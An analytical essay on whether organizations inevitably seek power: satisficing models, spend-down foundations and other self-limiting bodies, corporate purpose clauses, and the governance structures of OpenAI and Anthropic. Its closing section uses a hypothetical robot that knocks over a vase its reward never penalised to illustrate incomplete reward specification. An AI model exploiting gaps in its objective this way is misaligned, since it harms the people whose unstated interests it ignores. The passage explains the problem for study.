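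Now suppose the chain has rivals whose average sales were $100 million last year and grow by 10% a year. The weights are 0.5 for the old target, 0.2 for the chain's own sales and 0.3 for the rivals' sales. The first target is 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 = $98 million.

| Year | Target without rivals ($m) | Rivals' sales the year before ($m) | Target with rivals ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
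| 2 | 95.0 | 110.0 | 101.6 |
| 3 | 95.0 | 121.0 | 107.4 |
| 4 | 95.0 | 133.1 | 115.1 |

By the fourth year, the chain with rivals sells 21% more than the isolated one, although its managers also stop once they have done enough. If the rivals keep growing at 10% a year, the chain's growth will approach the same rate, and its sales will settle at about three quarters of theirs.

The rule doesn't explain why the rivals grow. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so if every firm followed the rule and stopped growing once it reached its target, no target would pass the highest starting figure. For targets to rise further, some firm has to overshoot its own, perhaps because of luck, a new product or an ambitious founder.

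In Philip Bromiley's 1991 version of satisficing, firms performing below the industry average aim for the average, and firms above it aim for about 5% more than they achieved last year. A firm that always met the 5% target would double its results in about 14 years, even with no competitor ahead of it.

Sinha and colleagues tested four versions of the rule against the sales targets set by teams of MBA students running a simulated battery business. The version that treated a team's own record and the industry's as separate standards fitted the targets best, and Bromiley's fitted worst. This is some evidence against automatic growth, but the teams played against the software rather than each other.

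Researchers also disagree about how much weight firms give their rivals' performance when setting targets, the crucial number in the bakery example. According to Sinha and colleagues, Henrich Greve got the best fit in a 2003 study by giving the industry's performance a weight of 0.8. They also cite *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (Mezias, Chen and Murphy, 2002), which followed the branches of a large bank and found that the previous target mattered most. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of rivals. *Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, argues that a firm's response depends on why it chose the organizations it compares itself with.

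### How firms react to falling short

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Japanese shipyards, where equipment is so specialized that an expansion is hard to undo. In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, Greve (2003) reported that shipbuilders spent more on research both when they performed poorly and when they had resources to spare. In *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm* (2003), he used the same two factors to explain the growth of their production assets.

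Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, tested whether a shipbuilder's size affected how it responded to low profits. They used 178 yearly records from 11 listed companies between 1974 and 1995, and compared each company's profits with its own recent past. When profits fell further below their usual level, small shipbuilders invested less in machinery and large ones invested more. Their estimates for return on equity, one measure of profit, imply that a further shortfall of ten percentage points went with about 7% less machinery at the smallest company and 31% more at the largest. With other measures, the results for large companies were weaker, and some of these companies did not clearly react. Profits relative to those of other shipbuilders made no clear difference.

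Audia and Greve argue that managers watch two levels of performance, the aspiration level and the point at which the company would fail. A large company can survive several bad years, so when profits are low, its managers focus on getting back to the aspiration level. The same profits may bring a small company close to failure, so its managers avoid risks. The explanation is plausible, and expansion did strain the finances of small shipbuilders more than those of large ones, but eleven companies in one industry are a narrow basis for a general rule.

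Larger reviews find a weak pattern. Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler (2023), in *Unfinished business*, combined 205 studies of how firms responded to their performance, for example by changing strategy, taking risks or spending more on research. As performance fell further below the aspiration level, responses increased, with an average correlation of −0.076, which accounts for about 0.6% of the variation. Above the aspiration level, they found no significant average relation. When they averaged the positive and negative correlations separately, the averages were significant, but sorting results by sign can produce that pattern from noise.

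*Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) analysed 156 studies and found average effects between −0.106 and 0.055, depending on the kind of firm, target and response. Another version of the analysis, *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, reports stronger evidence that firms search for solutions than that they change.

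The theory implies a limit on power-seeking only if firms ease off once they have enough. In these reviews, that is the least supported part of the theory, because performing above the aspiration level has no consistent effect. The average may combine firms that relax with firms that use their success to expand.

### The reply that firms behave as if they maximized

Many economists thought how managers made decisions hardly mattered. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman compared firms to an expert billiard player who can't do the physics but plays as if he could. Like Alchian, he relied on competition to remove firms that fell too far short of maximum profit. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Friedman and other eminent economists had treated research on how firms decide as outside economics.

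If Friedman is right, satisficing sets no lasting limit. But selection can only favour the best of the methods that firms have tried, so if every brewery wastes a twentieth of its malt, none will fail because of it. A firm with plenty of slack also can't be under much competitive pressure, since stronger competition would have eliminated the slack. Friedman's reply therefore applies better to wheat farmers than to the dominant companies whose power worries people most.

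Successful predictions about markets don't show that firms maximize. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* simulated two competing firms that followed simple behavioural rules and reproduced five of eight well-known patterns in industries with few sellers. Whether firms satisfice or maximize may not matter for predicting prices, but it matters more for predicting when an organization will stop, because a maximizer has a reason to take every further gain and a satisficer does not.

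Even where Friedman is right, competition forces firms to maximize profit, not power. A firm with no slack can spend little on influence unless that influence can lower its costs, as when restaurants lobby on the minimum wage.

### Whether enough stays enough

Satisficing limits how long an organization searches, but not how drastic the chosen option is. The house seller would accept $25,000 if that were the first offer. A company that needs slightly higher profits may take the first plan that works, which could be to buy its main competitor.

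Uncertainty about survival can also raise the limit. Suppose a charity breaks even on average, but its cash balance drifts up and down at random, with a standard deviation of $1 million over a year. If it starts with a reserve of R million dollars, its chance of running out of money within T years is

2(1 − Φ(R/√T))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The table gives the reserve it needs, in millions of dollars.

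| Acceptable chance of running out | Over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 | 10.4 | 32.9 |

Trustees who want a 99% chance of the charity lasting ten years can stop raising money for the reserve at about $8 million. Planning further ahead increases the reserve they need much more than accepting less risk does. If they want the charity to last forever, no reserve is large enough while it only breaks even on average, because its balance will eventually drift to zero. With an average surplus of $100,000 a year, a reserve of $23 million would give it a 99% chance of never running out.

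More uncertainty therefore makes a satisficing organization want a larger reserve, but not necessarily growth. The small shipbuilders in Audia and Greve's study seem to have protected themselves by investing less.

The limit on how much an organization seeks can disappear when "enough" depends on what others have. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) models people in a firm who each hold an option worth between 0 and 1 and draw a new one at random whenever they are dissatisfied. If each option has a 1% chance of changing value each period, people who are satisfied with 0.6 average about 0.79 in the long run. People who only want to match the average reach about 0.91, because each person's improvement raises the standard for everyone else.

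Options in that model can't be worth more than 1, but a company's cash has no upper limit. Two supermarket chains that fear a price war might each feel safe only if they have 10% more cash than the other. Each wants just enough to feel safe, but they can't both have more than the other, so each has a reason to keep adding to its reserves for as long as the other does.

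## Organizations that limit their size or close themselves

Some organizations divide at a set size, refuse money, or close on a date chosen in advance. The limit can come from a founder, a treaty, a community rule, the members' own interests, or an outside body such as a legislature. These cases are counterexamples to the claim that organizations always seek growth and survival. It is less clear how much power the organizations gave up, because money and influence can move elsewhere when an organization closes.

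### Foundations that spend everything

Most large foundations invest their endowment and give away roughly what it earns, so they can last indefinitely. A spend-down foundation gives away the endowment as well and then closes. In an early example from April 1928, Julius Rosenwald, the president of the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, told the trustees of the Rosenwald Fund to spend all of its roughly $20 million within 25 years of his death. In effect, he set this deadline to prevent goal displacement. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade* quotes his reasons. In his experience, trustees of large funds wanted to preserve the capital and often to add to it, and organizations that lasted indefinitely nearly always became bureaucratic. He also trusted later generations to meet their own needs.

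The Fund nearly ended much sooner. All its assets were in Sears shares, whose price fell from $190 before the 1929 crash to $10 in June 1932, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund* (2007). Rosenwald had died that January, leaving pledges that the Fund could not pay. His son Lessing and the Fund's president, Edwin Embree, obtained $200,000 from a Carnegie endowment and over $250,000 from a Rockefeller board. They still intended to close the Fund, but wanted to keep it going because it had promised money for school libraries and other projects. Embree closed it in 1948, nine years before the deadline. JTA's *Julius Rosenwald Fund Ends June 30; Expended $22,500,000 for “well-being of Manking* (1948) reported that the Fund had spent over $10 million on the education of Black Americans.

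The entrepreneur Chuck Feeney established The Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982. Atlantic's *Our Story* quotes him as seeing little reason to delay giving when worthwhile causes could use the money now. In 2002 the trustees decided to commit the whole endowment, nearly $4 billion, by 2016 and to close by 2020. They met both deadlines, and Atlantic gave away over $8 billion in all.

The decision to close made Atlantic bigger for several years. According to *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie, 2020), its staff peaked at 82 before the decision, at 100 in the next few years and at 124 between 2007 and 2011. Atlantic also began to spend more on advocacy to change laws and government budgets. Some organizations outside the United States came to rely on it for most of their income, and its chief operating officer admitted that a funder that makes a big difference leaves a big gap when it closes. Some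 of Atlantic's influence continued after it closed through people it had chosen, because it had set up organizations to outlast it, including two that its former programme directors ran and seven fellowship programmes for future leaders.

A little arithmetic shows why closing can increase a foundation's influence while it lasts. Suppose its investments earn a return *r* above inflation, and it spends the same real amount each year until the money runs out after *T* years. It can then spend

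1 / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*))

times as much each year as a permanent foundation with the same endowment. At a return of 5%, closing after 10 years allows about 2.6 times the spending and closing after 20 years allows 1.6 times. Closing after 50 years allows only 1.1 times, so a distant closing date makes little difference to what the foundation does in the meantime.

The Gates Foundation, the world's largest, has moved its planned closing date earlier. In 2006 it planned to spend all its money within 50 years of the deaths of its trustees, then Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett. It later planned to close within 20 years of Bill Gates's death, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Gates Foundation, the World’s Biggest Philanthropy, Announces Plans to Shutter* reported. In May 2025, Gates announced that it would close in 2045 after spending more than $200 billion, because he now thought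 it could achieve its goals sooner. That averages $10 billion a year, compared with about $4 billion in its first 25 years, not adjusted for inflation. The Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026) adds that wealthy countries have withdrawn tens of billions of dollars in health and development funding, so the foundation's share of the remaining funding is probably rising.

In January 2026 the foundation's board approved a record budget of $9 billion and a plan to cut up to 500 of its 2,375 posts by 2030. It also capped operating costs at $1.25 billion a year. According to Observer's *Gates Foundation Plans to Boost Giving and Cut Staff* (2026), these costs would otherwise have risen from 13% of spending to 18% by the end of the decade. Rosenwald worried about foundations spending too much on their own administrators, and a closing date two decades away was evidently not enough to prevent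 that.

Buffett, who had given the Gates Foundation more than $47 billion, left it out of his annual gifts in July 2026. The foundation replied that it still had the money to operate until 2045, according to Business Standard's *Warren Buffett cuts ties with Gates Foundation after Epstein disclosures*. Buffett died on 1 December and left the foundation nothing, but International Business Times UK's *Warren Buffett Dies at 96* reported that the plan to close in 2045 still stood. The plan is weaker evidence than Atlantic's closure because a future board might change it, but every revision so far has moved the closing date earlier.

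### Campaigns and treaties with an end

Freedom to Marry is a clearer case of an organization stopping because it had finished. The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded it in 2003 to win marriage for same-sex couples throughout the United States. On 26 June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that they had a constitutional right to marry, and Freedom to Marry closed early the next year. It could easily have taken up another gay rights issue, as the polio foundation looked for another disease, but other national organizations already worked on those issues. Wolfson went on to advise marriage campaigns abroad, so some of the organization's expertise remained in use after it closed.

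Governments sometimes write an end date into a treaty. Six countries created the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 under a treaty that would last fifty years from the day it took effect. The treaty expired on schedule in July 2002, but hardly any power returned to the member states. The wider European Community, which had shared its institutions with the coal and steel body since 1967, took over its remaining assets and the regulation of both industries.

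Deadlines for international courts have been less firm. The United Nations Security Council set up a tribunal in 1993 to try people accused of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and in 2003 it called on the tribunal to finish its work by 2010. The tribunal closed at the end of 2017. Much of the delay arose because Serbian police did not catch Ratko Mladić, the wartime commander of the Bosnian Serb army, until 2011, though the tribunal's staff may also have welcomed the extra years. The Security Council gave a successor body an initial term of four years to handle remaining appeals and other duties, then repeatedly extended that term.

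### Rules against size and wealth

The Hutterites are a Christian group who own their property in common and farm mainly on the North American prairies. When a colony reaches roughly 130 to 150 people, it usually divides. A larger colony would have too few responsible jobs for its adults, and families might split into factions. The colony saves for years to buy land and equipment for a daughter colony, and then about half its members move there.

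Division limits the size of each colony, but the Hutterites as a whole have been one of the fastest-growing populations in North America. Their numbers there rose from about 440 in 1880 to about 8,500 in 1950, an increase of over 4% a year, mostly because families were very large. At 4% a year, a colony of 75 people reaches 150 in about 18 years. After 70 years and three rounds of division, it would have become eight colonies with nearly 1,200 people in total, though no colony had ever exceeded 150. Someone who studied only one colony would miss this growth. Each division requires more land. In the 1940s the Canadian province of Alberta began to restrict Hutterite land purchases, and some colonies there founded daughter colonies in Saskatchewan and Montana instead.

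Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship that two alcoholics started in Ohio in 1935, limits its wealth and its involvement in public affairs. Under the Twelve Traditions, which its members adopted in 1950, AA groups fund themselves and decline outside contributions. AA's central office limits how much it accepts even from members. The groups do not finance or endorse other enterprises, and AA takes no position on public issues. The Traditions warn that problems of money, property and prestige could divert the groups from helping alcoholics. AA's trustees had already turned down a $10,000 bequest in 1948.

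These rules have not kept AA small. It has about two million members, partly because a new group needs little more than a room and a few alcoholics who want to stop drinking. American judges have often sent drunk drivers to its meetings, which gives AA influence it did not have to lobby for. Members who want to change policy work through other organizations. Marty Mann, one of the first women to recover in AA, founded a separate body in 1944 to campaign for better public understanding of alcoholism. AA gave up more than Atlantic did in one respect, because it does not choose, fund or direct those organizations.

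### Members who would lose by growing

Many owners of small businesses say they don't want to expand, but an organization's members can also keep it small to make more money. The economist Benjamin Ward showed in 1958 that workers who share their firm's income may prefer a smaller workforce than an ordinary owner would employ.

Suppose a law firm with *n* lawyers has revenue of *n*(1,000 − 10*n*) thousand dollars a year and fixed costs of $1 million. An owner who could hire lawyers at $300,000 each would make the most profit with 35 of them. If the lawyers are partners who share the income equally, each receives

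1,000 − 10*n* − 1,000/*n*

thousand dollars. This is highest with ten partners, who get $800,000 each. With 35 partners, each would get only about $621,000. The partners may be just as greedy as the owner, but their greed keeps the firm small. If they can hire salaried lawyers without making them partners, as most large law firms do, they have the same reason to expand as the owner. The limit then applies to the number of people who share control, and the firm itself can keep growing.

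### Agencies that expire unless renewed

A sunset law ends a government agency on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. Supporters hoped the laws would make agencies justify their existence and would end the useless ones. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and most of the agencies closed were minor.

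Texas has kept its sunset law and reviews most agencies about every twelve years. Since 1977 the state has abolished around 90 agencies this way, but other agencies took over the work of more than half of them. The renewal deadline also gives power to whoever controls the vote. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing five licensing boards, including the one that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the renewal bill as leverage to get a special session on other laws he wanted. The governor called the session, and the legislature renewed the boards that summer.

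Sunset laws are evidence that outsiders can make an organization's survival conditional, which matters for the argument from containment. Agencies may still care about surviving, and one that faces a deadline has more reason than usual to seek legislators' support. In 1969, two members of Congress proposed a similar rule, which would have limited new private foundations to 25 years after the donor's death. Congress did not adopt it, so spending down remained the donor's choice.

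### Why self-limiting organizations are easy to overlook

Any survey of existing organizations leaves out those that have closed. Suppose donors create 100 foundations every year. Half close after 25 years and half last forever. After a century, 1,250 of the temporary foundations and 5,000 of the permanent ones will be open. Only one in five foundations in a survey would then have a closing date, although half of all donors had chosen one. After two centuries, the share would be about one in nine.

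Organizations that stay small are also easy to miss. A list of a country's largest employers leaves out firms whose owners chose to keep them small, and a historian is more likely to find the archives of a large monastery than of a hermitage. But some self-limiting organizations are unusually visible. Atlantic Philanthropies published several volumes about its experience, and newspapers around the world covered the Gates Foundation's plan to close. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such organizations are.

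Loren Renz and David Wolcheck surveyed over a thousand American family foundations for *Perpetuity or Limited Lifespan* (2009). About 12% planned to close eventually, 63% expected to last forever, and the rest had not decided. The survey probably understates how many donors had chosen to limit their foundation's lifespan, because it covered only foundations that still existed. It also recorded intentions, which may change. The 12% figure cannot be generalized to campaigns, communities or firms, which have quite different reasons for closing or staying small.

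### What the counterexamples refute

Atlantic, Freedom to Marry and the Rosenwald Fund show that organizations do not always seek to survive, and Hutterite colonies show that they do not always seek to grow. The weak conclusion, that power-seeking does not require evolved drives, does not depend on organizations always doing either.

The closures are also compatible with instrumental convergence, because an organization that has achieved its goal, or can achieve more by spending all its money, has no instrumental reason to continue. It may still have reasons to seek money and influence before it closes. Atlantic hired staff and built alliances, and the Rosenwald Fund borrowed from richer foundations to get through the Depression. A planned closure limits how long an organization holds power and may encourage it to use more of that power before it closes.

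These cases most weaken the claim that survival eventually displaces an organization's original purpose. The Rosenwald Fund closed sixteen years after its founder's death, nine years before its deadline. But Embree, its president, had shared Rosenwald's distrust of permanent foundations from the start and was still in charge, so the case doesn't show whether the deadline would have held under a president who wanted the Fund to last.

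## Whether a charter can hold an organization to its purpose

The Rosenwald Fund closed early under a president who already agreed with its founder. A founder who can't choose every future president can instead write the organization's purpose into its charter. The charter matters for the argument from containment because it is the nearest thing an organization has to a written objective. LeCun expected AI to be easier to control than companies because engineers can write its objective directly, but governments once wrote companies' objectives too.

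A written purpose limits an organization's power only if it names the ends the organization may pursue and the law voids or punishes acts that serve other ends. Somebody also needs standing to challenge a breach in court.

### How companies escaped their stated objects

For most of their history, corporations got their charters one at a time from a ruler or legislature, and some charters lapsed unless renewed, as the East India Company's did. Pollman's *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (2021) goes back to a French monastery's charter from 625, which committed its monks to praying for the Church and the king. Early American charters gave a business a narrow set of purposes, often together with a monopoly or the right to take land. Under the ultra vires ("beyond the powers") rule, courts could void anything a corporation did outside its purposes. A state could also revoke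 a corporation's charter if the corporation abused it. Many shareholders were merchants and farmers who used the road or bank they had invested in, so they had a practical reason to keep it to its purpose.

In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule strictly in *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche*. The company's registered objects included making railway carriages and working as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors agreed to finance a railway in Belgium that a contractor named Riche would build. The company later backed out, and Riche sued. The judges decided that "general contractors" covered only work connected with mechanical engineering, so the railway was outside the company's objects. The contract was therefore void from the start, and even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid.

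The judges wanted to protect shareholders and creditors, who had relied on the stated objects. But when the directors exceeded the limit, Riche bore the loss and the company escaped a contract it no longer wanted. Banks had a similar experience with English local councils, whose powers come from statute. In 1991 the House of Lords ruled that councils had no power to enter interest-rate swaps, which some had used to bet on interest rates, and the ruling left banks facing losses of hundreds of millions of pounds.

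Company founders wanted more freedom, so their lawyers began to list every business a company might ever enter. In 1918 the House of Lords allowed a rubber company to underwrite shares in an oil company, because the last of its thirty or so objects clauses declared them all independent of each other. In 1966 the Court of Appeal accepted a clause that let directors add any business they thought would go well with the existing ones. Lenders and suppliers also wanted contracts they could rely on, and European law required Britain to protect outsiders who dealt with a company in good faith. Under the Companies Act 2006, a British company's objects are unlimited unless its articles restrict them, and a breach of those restrictions is mainly a matter between directors and shareholders.

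In the United States, much of the early pressure for change came from opponents of corruption. Politicians who granted charters individually could reward their friends with monopolies, and they lost that power once anyone could incorporate on standard terms. Businesses then pressed for broader purposes. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter confined it to rail transport within the state, so it persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company for general business. The railroad then used that company to buy railways elsewhere. By 1875, according to Pollman, general incorporation laws tended to allow any lawful business, with exceptions such as banks and railways.

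Competition among the states for incorporations sped up a change that was already well under way. In the late 1880s New Jersey began to let corporations own shares in one another, which attracted large industrial combinations and the fees they paid. When New Jersey tightened its laws in 1913, companies turned to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, more lenient laws and wanted the revenue. Delaware still lets a corporation pursue "any lawful business or purposes". Few investors had reason to object, because shareholders who invest for a return, rather than to get a road built past their mill, hardly care which business produces it.

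The word "lawful" still imposes a limit. Directors breach their duty if they choose to break the law, even when they believe it will make shareholders richer. But this limit restricts only the means a company may use, so the company can still expand into any legal industry.

### Public benefit corporations and their critics

Some founders wanted a binding purpose again. The controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, tried to protect its public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against them, holding that the directors of a for-profit corporation may not adopt a policy that openly aims not to maximize the corporation's value for shareholders.

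Since 2013, Delaware has offered an alternative called the public benefit corporation. Its charter names a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to illustrate the difference. Elon Musk offered so much more than the advisers to Twitter's directors thought the company was worth that the directors had a duty to sell, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered such doubts.

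Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Customers, neighbours and other members of the public cannot sue. Directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest lose only if no sensible person could have approved their decision. Since 2020, a simple majority of the votes has been enough to remove the public benefit from a charter, unless the charter requires a larger one.

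The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita think that corporate promises to serve people other than shareholders are mostly empty. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, replaced its support for shareholder primacy with a commitment to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies whose chief executives had signed the statement whether their boards had approved it. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said no, which suggests that the executives didn't expect the statement to change much.

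With Kobi Kastiel, Bebchuk and Tallarita then studied over a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states where the law let directors consider groups other than shareholders. The directors obtained good prices for shareholders, and often benefits for executives, but very little protection for workers. Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that promises to serve other groups make executives less accountable to shareholders and weaken the case for regulation.

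The Oxford economist Colin Mayer replied that this evidence comes from companies whose directors answer only to shareholders, so it can't show how directors would behave if the law required every company to state a purpose and held directors responsible for it. *Should Corporations have a Purpose?* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) defends a more modest use, in which a company voluntarily states a purpose to commit itself to the core policies of its business. Mayer is right about what the evidence covers, but his answer depends on enforcement, which is the weakest part of public benefit corporations.

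### Foundation owners and attorneys general

A founder can give control of a company to an owner with a set purpose, such as a foundation, instead of relying on shareholders to enforce one. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, but holds about 77% of the votes. Its purposes are to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. A Danish government agency supervises foundations of this kind.

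Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners. Part of the difference may come from the kind of company that founders give to foundations. If foundation ownership does contribute to the difference, then a purpose clause can help an organization survive, since one of the foundation's purposes is to keep the company stable.

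Foundation ownership doesn't guarantee good conduct. In 2023 the British pharmaceutical industry's association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years because it had sponsored courses on weight management without making its involvement clear. But the foundation can act when it wants to. In 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation demanded a thorough change of the board. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chairman. Thomsen and Henry Hansmann had earlier found that foundation-owned companies do better when the foundation's board keeps more distance from the company's managers.

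Charities have no shareholders, and American law mostly leaves it to state attorneys general to enforce their purposes. In 2002 the trust that funds a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, tried to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company to diversify its investments. The sale was very unpopular in the town, and the attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop it. The trust gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that abandoning the sale cost the trust about $850 million. The attorney general had real power over the charity, but he seems to have used it more for the town and its voters than for the children.

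### OpenAI's successive structures

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped return, while the nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity pressed for his return. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats on the board. The directors had clear legal authority, but they lost to people who could take the money and staff elsewhere.

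In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. It wanted to become more commercial mainly because advanced AI needs far more capital than donors will give. Critics, including former employees, objected that the change would break OpenAI's founding promise, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already examining its plans. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

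Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its business is a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Investors hold ordinary shares without the old cap on returns. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the conditions in OpenAI's agreement with California. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The regulators also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

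The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that these terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she said it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to disclose so little. Many people sit on both boards, and she expects the possible profits to dazzle them. OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a director of the foundation only. So is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. Under OpenAI's ordinary procedure, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule that decision.

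Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to enforce its original purpose himself by suing for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without deciding whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk owns a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk said he would appeal.

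### Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, chose a different design for their company. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees choose their own successors and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust's power grew in stages until it could elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would balance profit and public benefit when its decisions could have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

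*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a rule allowing a large majority of stockholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising over time. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). One of the trust's four board seats was also vacant, leaving three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not. The chief executive could break a tie.

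Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The prospectus justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

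It is less clear how freely the trust can choose the other four. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that one of them also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If so, the trustees can choose only three of the seven directors on their own. This is weak evidence, because HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' reports, partly by machine. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust.

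A Los Angeles Times columnist complains in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have no voice and must trust the founders to do the right thing. The shareholders' lack of power is partly an advantage for someone who fears that investors will push safety aside, but it offers no protection if the founders themselves go wrong. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is a gamble on their character. Frazier had also seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

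Commercial pressure can also come from suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion buying or leasing computing power and other infrastructure, compared with revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Commitments of that size would make a long pause expensive, no matter who elects the directors.

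Anthropic had already weakened a promise to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, and earlier versions committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. The new policy also provides for roadmaps and risk reports, which could help outsiders judge the company's conduct. Critics answered that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping is against the company's interests.

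The policy is not part of the charter, so Anthropic could change it without asking its shareholders or a court. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise isn't in the charter either, and a later board could revise it in the same way.

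### What a written objective leaves out

Neither OpenAI's stated purpose nor Anthropic's defines what would benefit humanity, and their governing documents mostly specify who will decide that. Economists have a reason to expect this. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that a contract cannot cover every event, so it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out.

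*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this line of research to AI by comparing the reward function a designer gives an AI system to a contract that leaves things out. Suppose a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. If the designer never thought of vases, the robot loses no points for knocking it over, and going round it takes longer, whereas a human porter with the same instructions would go round.

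A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but it wouldn't cover the next obstacle, which might be a sleeping cat. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes the ideal as a complete contingent contract, one that specifies the right behaviour in every situation. People rarely write anything close to one, because they can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and some things that matter are hard to measure.

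Rewarding only what is easy to measure can make matters worse, because strong rewards for one task draw effort away from others, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get higher scores but less curious students, and might do better with a fixed salary. Similarly, a designer who can't measure everything that matters may do better to reward an AI system less strongly for what can be measured.

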